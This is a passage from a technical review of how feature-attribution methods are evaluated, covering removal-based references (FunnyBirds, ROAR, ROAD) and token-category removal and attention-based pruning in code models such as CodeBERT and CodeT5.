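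A different method performed best on each network, and retraining the same network could change rho by up to about 0.06, enough to reverse the ranking of Grad-CAM and RISE on VGG-16. The methods did much better at other tasks. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients assigned more importance to the correct parts 98% of the time when used to explain two different species, but its rho for the order of importance was only 0.18. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods tend to find the important areas but do not reliably show how important each one is.

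Some of the low values may be due to redundancy, which clean removal does not prevent. The designers made 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which gives 2,592 possible birds. With 50 species drawn at random, there is about an 81% chance that no other species has the same combination of tail, wings and beak as a given bird. Such a bird can be identified without its eyes or feet, and the training also rewards the model for doing so. Removing either part may therefore have almost no effect, and their order in the ranking could be due to noise.

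*DECAF* (You, 2026) used the same birds to test how much the ranking of parts depends on how they are removed. It compared rankings from the original clean removal, from filling in the part from surrounding pixels, and from covering it with background texture. The size of the clean-removal effect had an average rho of only 0.32 with the effects of the other two operations. For ViT-B/16, the value was 0.28, although the same effect sizes had a rho of 0.98 with the original reference. The filled-in birds were unlike anything in the training data, so this comparison combines the effect of a different replacement with the effect of an unfamiliar image.

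The best method also changed with the removal operation. DECAF, You's own method, reveals the intact and altered images in stages and measures how consistently the model responds to the difference. DECAF agreed less with clean removal than the plain removal effect did (0.79 against 0.91), but more with the other two operations (0.41 against 0.32).

### The in-domain single deletion score

The 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues applies this kind of test to real photographs. They trained existing networks for another 30 rounds, blanking one random patch out of 16 in half of the images. At test time they blanked each patch in turn, recorded how far the network's score for the correct class fell, and compared the 16 drops with the attribution totals for the same patches. The in-domain single deletion score is the average rho between the drops and the totals over all test photographs. "In-domain"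 means that the altered images resemble the training images, and the proportions also match.

The table shows results for ResNet-50, with and without the extra training, alongside the FunnyBirds results.

| Method | ImageNet, extra training | ImageNet, no extra training | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
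| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| RISE | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Input × gradient | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Grad-CAM ranked first by a clear margin without the extra training, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of random pixel values ranked first with it. The change could mean that unfamiliar gaps had favoured Grad-CAM, or that the extra training had altered the network. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.89 across all the methods. You's reproduction of the test gave almost the same scores for both versions of Integrated Gradients.

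The random baseline's lead is surprising because the blanked patches contained zeros, so the zero baseline should have had the advantage according to the argument about matching baselines. The sky-and-road example shows why a match guarantees agreement in a linear model, but ResNet-50 is far from linear.

BagNet scored 0.80, far above every method applied to ResNet-50. It evaluates small squares of the image separately and averages the evidence, so the patches' contributions are nearly additive, and attributions should therefore agree with removal effects. The low scores for ResNet-50 may partly reflect patches that interact or replace one another, not only faults in the attribution methods. Scores also fell as ResNets became deeper, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that testing patches one at a time treats them as independent.

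Preparing the network reduced the influence of the replacement value. When Hesse and colleagues used random noise instead of zeros in both training and testing, the new ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. With blurred patches, the correlation was 0.96. These correlations compare only the rankings of methods, so the order of the patches within each photograph may still have changed.

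The extra training also makes the reference describe a slightly different network. The probability given to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and further-trained ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. That is reassuring for a benchmark of attribution methods, but someone auditing a network already in use would still need to show that the two versions rely on the same things.

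### Planting a feature the model must use

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues built a reference without removing anything. They took photographs of two similar bird species and randomly reassigned the labels, so that the birds' appearance no longer predicted the label. They then altered the images with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A model can do much better than guessing only if it uses the alteration.

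If each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, a model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5 the limit is 50%, so a model that reaches 95% on a reasonably large test set must be using the watermark. With r = 1 the labels are intact, and high accuracy no longer shows that the model uses the watermark, because it could be recognising the species instead.

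Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of the attribution should then fall inside the area where the alterations occur. SHAP, the best of five methods, placed an average of 69% there. Random scores would have placed about 40% there, because the area covered 40% of the image.

They also gave beer reviews random labels and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. The model was over 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention went to these articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of each review mattered, one model attended almost exclusively to them, but others trained the same way did not, although they were just as accurate.

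Planting information in a dataset guarantees that it is there, but not that a model uses it. An earlier dataset placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted the label, and its creators treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these images could also classify the animals without the backgrounds. They object similarly to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares models whose training images differ in how well an object predicts the label. If a model classifies backgrounds, a more predictive object should supposedly receive more attribution, but the model could ignore the object. With the artificial MRI scans, too, the network hardly used a sequence that was informative by design.

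A study by You tested this directly on forest cover data. He added a yes-or-no factor whose effect on the label should reverse when a second feature changed, and trained five kinds of model on it. The effect reversed in 82% of test cases for random forests and 74% for small neural networks. For the other three models, it almost never reversed and mostly vanished. One of these, logistic regression, cannot represent such a reversal without an added interaction term, but the other two, both boosted-tree models, could have learned it and did not.

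Reassigning the labels closes this gap for one feature, because nothing else in the data can replace that feature. It does not show whether the model responds to the watermark or to its absence, so Zhou and colleagues count attribution anywhere an alteration could appear. It also does not rank several features that all matter, which is the purpose of class ablation. Planting a feature is therefore better suited to checking whether a method can find something the model certainly uses.

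### From rendered parts to natural categories

Results on FunnyBirds carry over to photographs to some extent. Hesse and colleagues scored 19 methods on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.67. Several of the methods are variants of one another, so this is weaker evidence than 19 independent methods would give. It is less certain that the results carry over to other kinds of image. Multiplying the input by its gradient gave the best ranking of MRI sequences in the first glioma study, but did poorly on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet.

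In another test, on natural photographs with labelled parts, rho was 0.48 for occluding whole parts and 0.29 for Integrated Gradients. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because the reference also comes from removing parts.

Natural categories are harder to test cleanly than the birds' parts. Every complete bird has the same five parts, and their designs are combined at random, so one part is little help in predicting another. A real kitchen may have no chairs or ten, and its sink usually comes with a tap and a worktop. *FunnyBirds* could prepare its models for every missing part because a renderer produced the training images. Doing the same for rooms would require thousands of convincing photographs with whole categories missing, and the resulting model would not be the one in use. *AttributionLab* (2023), another fully synthetic test, concedes that its settings may look primitive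 compared with real data and presents them as a laboratory check before deployment.

Researchers still use these tests, sometimes to evaluate methods that do not remove parts cleanly themselves. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses FunnyBirds to evaluate a method that explains a prediction through concepts such as "yellow beak". When building its internal representation of each concept, the method avoids filling the surroundings with zeros because this creates artefacts at the edges. But to weight each concept in the final explanation, it sets the concept's region to zero and measures the fall in the predicted probability. That weight may therefore include the effect of an unfamiliar gap.

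An experimenter who has only natural photographs can at least measure the problem by filling the gaps in two ways and comparing the resulting reference rankings. If the correlation between these rankings is as low as the 0.32 that You found on the birds, no attribution ranking can agree closely with both.

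## Removing token categories and retraining the model

Another way to keep gaps from confusing a model is to train a new one on data with those parts already removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach for photographs and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers studying models of program code later applied it to whole categories of tokens, which is a form of class ablation.

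### How remove-and-retrain works

ROAR tests one attribution method at a time:

1. Train a network on intact images, then use the attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels (the top 10%, for example) with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
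4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

As in a deletion test, a steeper fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and compared the methods with a random order and a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the original network.

Retraining makes a large difference because the new network learns from inputs with the same gaps. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, not from lost information.

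The standard methods (gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided BackProp) all did worse than the random order. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from several noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

### The new model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information. Testing several levels of removal should reveal this redundancy, because accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. *GANMEX* (2020), which describes a method for explaining why a model chose one class over another, takes a more cautious view, treating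 ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset.

An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows how different these two things can be. They generated data with 16 measurements:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends only on the signal z, and a is zero for 12 of the 16 measurements. All 16 contain the same background noise η, in amounts given by d, plus a little noise of their own, ε. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 measurements without signal first, as if an attribution method had ranked them highest. A linear model soon deteriorated without retraining, but when it was retrained its performance did not drop until all 12 were gone. They count this in favour of ROAR because they regard the ranking as the worst possible.

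But the original model does use those 12 measurements. If one measurement contains signal plus noise and another contains only the noise, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. Working out the best linear fit for the formula above gives measurement i a weight proportional to

aᵢ − dᵢ · (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01)

For the 12 measurements without signal, aᵢ is zero but the weight generally is not. The model uses these measurements to cancel the noise, so it fails without them. A retrained model cancels the noise with whichever measurements remain. An attribution method that gave substantial scores to the 12 measurements would be right about the original model, but ROAR would penalise it.

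ROAR also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. Class ablation with retraining needs far fewer networks. Five categories require five new models, or a few more to check for random variation, and the same models can be used to check every attribution method.

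### ROAD's alternative to retraining

A retrained network can also learn from the gaps left by removal. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can use the position of the blank area to answer, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR scores the method poorly.

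Rong and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on nothing but maps of which pixels an attribution method had selected, without any of the pixels' colours. For one method, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They describe the problem with the equation

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

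where x′ is the altered image, C the class, M the map of removed pixels, and I the information that one gives about another. The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels contribute, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the map reveals. If the network can read the map from the altered image, the last term is zero and the leak counts in full. If the gaps are invisible, the last two terms nearly cancel.

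Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore tries to hide the gaps. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. With these replacements, retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight attribution methods. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. When a fixed colour filled the gaps instead, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues conclude that experimenters can skip the retraining, which cuts the time for one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

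The eight methods were all versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided BackProp, so the correlations might be lower for a more varied set of methods. ROAD also shares ROAR's main limitation, because filling a gap from its surroundings can bring back the missing information, much as retraining can.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites two other studies that found problems with fixed replacement values. But ROAD's solution, averaging neighbouring pixels, suits scattered pixels better than whole objects. A removed chair would become a smooth patch that might still be recognisable by its outline. Averaging also has no obvious equivalent for program tokens, since a bracket and a variable name have no average.

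### A test with almost nothing to lose

Even with retraining, ROAR may fail to separate attribution methods. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) applied ROAR to five methods on two tables of real data, one about incomes and one about credit-card defaults. For each method, Katakam averaged the attribution scores over the training records (only 500 for LIME, which is slow), replaced the top-ranked columns with their averages, and retrained a network. Katakam then measured the area under the accuracy curve as the share of removed columns rose from 0% to 50%. A smaller area is better, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the average accuracy.

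| Dataset | Accuracy with all columns | Range of areas | Range of average accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.5% | 0.3940 to 0.4005 | 78.8% to 80.1% |
| Credit-card default | 77.4% | 0.3743 to 0.3834 | 74.9% to 76.7% |

Katakam concludes that all five methods found comparably important columns, but the credit data could hardly have led to a different conclusion. About 78% of the people in this widely used dataset did not default, so always predicting "no default" would be slightly more accurate than the network with all its columns. Removing informative columns cannot reduce accuracy much if the network gains no accuracy from them. On the income data, about 75% of people are in the larger group, so accuracy could fall only about six points before it matched that of always predicting that group.

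The same methods differed clearly on artificial data for which Katakam could calculate correct scores. In a task where the columns worked in combination, the average rank correlation with the correct scores ranged from 0.230 for LIME to 0.534 for AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, but LIME had the best ROAR result on the credit data. The two tests measure different things, because ROAR used one ranking for all records and the artificial test scored each record separately. The artificial test also has a weakness, because its correct scores come from the rule that generated the labels, and the network may have learned a different rule.

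### Removing categories of tokens from programs

In *Natural Is the Best*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed categories of tokens to find out which parts of a program a language model can do without. They wanted to make models cheaper to run by shortening the programs, and they named the resulting method SlimCode. Their main experiments used CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models already trained on large collections of code. For each category, they deleted its tokens from all the training, validation and test programs, then fine-tuned the model on the shortened programs. This is a milder form of retraining than ROAR's, because both models had already learned from intact code.

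The programs were Java methods, short blocks of code that each carry out one job. A method begins with a signature, which gives its name and inputs. The categories were:

- **Method signatures**, such as `readFile(String filename)`.
- **Identifiers**, mainly the names of variables.
- **Method calls**, in which the program runs another method, such as `reader.close()`.
- **Control structures**, such as `if` and `while` together with their conditions.
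- **Symbols**, meaning brackets, separators and operators.

In the code-search task, the model had to find the program that matched a description. The performance measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. CodeBERT scored 0.743 on complete programs. The table shows the percentage of this score that CodeBERT lost when each category was removed. Readers can calculate the last two columns from the published results.

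| Category removed | Share of tokens | Loss | Loss from random removal of the same size | Loss per 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method signatures | 15.96% | 12.65% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Identifiers | 15.48% | 12.52% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Method calls | 37.47% | 8.21% | 12.1% | 2.2% |
| Control structures | 11.90% | 3.77% | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Symbols | 51.38% | 2.83% | About 18% | 0.6% |

### Allowing for the size of a category

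Wang, Li and colleagues also removed random tokens and fine-tuned the models on what remained. CodeBERT lost 4.98% of its score when 10% of the tokens were missing, 6.59% at 20%, 10.09% at 30%, 12.79% at 40% and 17.77% at 50%. Drawing straight lines between these points gives a comparison for each category. Method calls make up 37.47% of the tokens, which is 0.747 of the way from 30% to 40%, so the expected loss from random removal is

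10.09 + 0.747 × (12.79 − 10.09) = 12.1%

Removing method calls reduced performance by only 8.21%, about two-thirds of the drop from removing random tokens. The drop was also smaller for control structures than for random tokens, and for symbols it was about a sixth as large. For signatures and identifiers, it was about twice as large as for random tokens, so their importance does not come from their size.

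Dividing the loss by the number of tokens changes the ranking. Method calls rank above control structures by total loss but below them per token (2.2% against 3.2%). Signatures and identifiers also swap places, although they are nearly tied on both measures.

Method calls and control structures swap places after dividing by frequency mostly because they differ in size. Random removal also causes more loss per token when fewer tokens are removed. The loss is 4.4% per 10% of tokens at the size of the control structures and 3.2% at the size of the method calls. Dividing by frequency therefore tends to make a small category look important even if its tokens matter no more than random ones. Comparing each category with random removal of the same size is a better correction, because it does not assume that every additional token matters equally. On this comparison the two categories are almost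 equal, at 0.71 and 0.68 of the expected loss.

The random comparison could make all five categories look less important than they are. The model can adapt when the same category is missing from every program, but random removal damages each program differently, which may be harder to learn from.

The results also depend on the model. Random removal affected CodeT5 less, reducing its performance by only 1.60% when 10% of tokens were removed and 3.07% when 20% were. By the same calculation, removing as many random tokens as there are in control structures would reduce its performance by 1.9%. Removing the control structures themselves reduced it by 2.54%, so for CodeT5 they mattered more than random tokens.

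### Categories that share tokens

The five shares in the table add up to 132% because one token can belong to several categories. For example, the call `reader.close()` contains a variable name and three or more symbols, and it may appear inside the condition of an `if` statement. Deleting method calls therefore also deletes some of the identifiers, symbols and control structures.

This complicates any comparison with an attribution ranking. If the experimenter adds up the scores in each category, the score for a bracket inside a call counts twice, once for calls and once for symbols. The removal effects overlap as well, so their sum is a poor measure of redundancy in the model. Two categories would appear to interact only because removing the first also removed part of the second. Symbols can also lower a category's average. If they make up half of the tokens in method calls and contribute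 almost nothing, the average contribution of the other tokens must be about twice the average for calls.

The simplest solution is to assign each token to only one category before removing anything. SlimCode does this when it shortens programs. For example, it treats a symbol in a signature as a symbol, but a variable name in a signature as part of the signature. Repeating the removal experiment with these separate categories would give a cleaner reference ranking.

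### How the order changes with the task

Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on code summarisation, in which the model writes a short description of a program. They scored the descriptions with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences the model's description shares with a human-written one.

| Category removed | CodeBERT, loss in BLEU-4 | CodeT5, loss in BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
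| Method signatures | 14.64% | 18.94% |
| Identifiers | 3.83% | 4.88% |
| Method calls | 2.21% | 0.88% |
| Symbols | 0.59% | 0.73% |
| Control structures | 0.05% | 0.54% |

Signatures matter most in summarisation, probably because a method's name often resembles its description. Control structures drop to last place for both models, and removing them had almost no effect on CodeBERT. Wang, Li and colleagues describe their overall order as independent of the task, but the summarisation results don't support ranking control structures level with method calls and above symbols.

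They also tested GPT-4, without retraining, on 400 code-search examples. It judged whether a program matched a description, and was right 85% of the time on complete programs. Accuracy fell to 65% without control structures, 66% without identifiers, 70% without calls, 70% without signatures, and 78% without symbols. Control structures had moved from fourth place to first. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 needs them because it reasons through a program step by step. The lack of retraining could also explain the change, as could the different model and performance measure, and this comparison cannot separate these causes.

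### What pruning reveals about attention

SlimCode was a response to DietCode, which shortens programs using attention weights. In *Diet Code Is Healthy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much attention each token received from the other tokens in CodeBERT, averaged over all layers and attention heads. They then removed the statements and tokens with the least attention and fine-tuned the model on the rest. With 40% of the code removed, MRR was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for random removal and 0.74 for complete programs, so attention was at least somewhat better than chance at finding useful tokens.

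SlimCode instead removes tokens in an order derived from the category experiments, starting with the categories whose removal reduced performance least. It outperformed DietCode, which Wang, Li and colleagues took as a reason not to rely on attention. But *LEANCODE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) went back to using attention and outperformed SlimCode. The table shows CodeBERT's MRR on code search with the removal setting at 50%.

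| Method | Basis for removing tokens | Fine-tuned on shortened programs | Programs shortened only for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DietCode | Average attention between tokens | 0.651 | 0.429 |
| SlimCode | Removal effects of categories | 0.719 | 0.594 |
| LeanCode | Attention used for the task | – | 0.688 |

The two result columns are not directly comparable. In the first, SlimCode cut programs to a maximum of 100 tokens, so a program with 90 tokens lost nothing. In the second, every program lost half its tokens. The much lower scores in the second column therefore reflect heavier removal as well as the lack of fine-tuning. LeanCode's advantage over SlimCode also depends on how much code is removed. With CodeBERT, SlimCode was slightly better at 10% and 20% removal, and LeanCode was better from 30% onward.

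LeanCode measures attention at the point where the model produces its answer. For code search, CodeBERT bases its decision on one special token that summarises the input, so LeanCode uses the attention from this token to the others in the last layer. For summarisation, it uses the attention to the program from the part of the model that generates the summary.

These choices produce very different scores. In DietCode's averages, method signatures received about 1.8 times as much attention as `case` statements, the lowest category. The ratio was 44 in the attention of the summary token and 3.3 in the attention used for writing descriptions. The researchers averaged the scores in different ways, so the ratios are only a rough guide. But the order of the categories also changes, with method calls receiving more attention than `for` loops in code search and less in summarisation. A finding about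 "attention" therefore applies only to the weights that the researchers examined.

Successful pruning is only indirect evidence that an attribution method is faithful, because it shows only that the remaining tokens are enough for the task. If a method's name and a comment contain the same information, pruning can safely delete either one, but a faithful explanation of a model that uses both should credit both. Fine-tuning makes this problem worse, as retraining does in ROAR.

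The pruning methods differ in more than their scores. DietCode deletes whole statements before it deletes single tokens, and LeanCode does not. LeanCode also averages each token's score separately for each type of statement, so `filename` can score high in a signature and low in a condition. Either difference could explain part of LeanCode's advantage. SlimCode has a different advantage because its deletion order came from removal experiments on the same two tasks.

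Wang, Li and colleagues also object that attention varies between models. The attention scores of the top 1,000 tokens in CodeBERT and CodeT5 had a rank correlation of only 0.43. This is a drawback if one pruning rule has to work for every model, but it may not be a drawback for explaining a model, because two models can rely on different tokens, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

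### A more direct comparison

*Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati, 2022) reports attention scores by token category, which allow a closer equivalent to class ablation. It studies CodeBERT on essentially the same Java summarisation data as SlimCode, and measures the attention given to each kind of token by the part of the model that writes the text. The scores are averages per token, so multiplying each category's average by its number of tokens gives its share of the total. The table lists these categories beside their nearest equivalents in SlimCode, with each method's name and inputs combined as its signature.

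| Attention category | Removal category | Average attention (relative) | Share of total attention | Loss per 10% of tokens | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method name and inputs | Method signatures | 19.7 | 16% | 12.9% | 14.64% |
| Method calls | Method calls | 10.5 | 6% | 0.6% | 2.21% |
| Local variables | Identifiers | 10.0 | 14% | 2.4% | 3.83% |
| Other, mostly punctuation | Symbols | 7.5 | 47% | 0.1% | 0.59% |
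| Language keywords | Control structures | 5.6 | 6% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

Average attention matches the loss per token well (Spearman's rho = 0.9). Only calls and variables are in the wrong order, and their attention scores are nearly equal. Total attention matches total loss much less well (rho = 0.4), because punctuation receives almost half of the attention although the model can do without it. Attention seems to be a good guide to the importance of a typical token but a poor one for a whole category.

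With five categories, even a rho of 0.9 is not statistically significant, and the two studies' categories only roughly correspond. For example, SlimCode's method calls include their brackets and inputs, while Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues counted only method names. The attention scores also come from a model trained on complete programs, whereas each removal effect comes from a model trained without that category. Removing the same categories from the first model's input without retraining it would test its attention weights more directly, although that model would not have been trained on incomplete programs.
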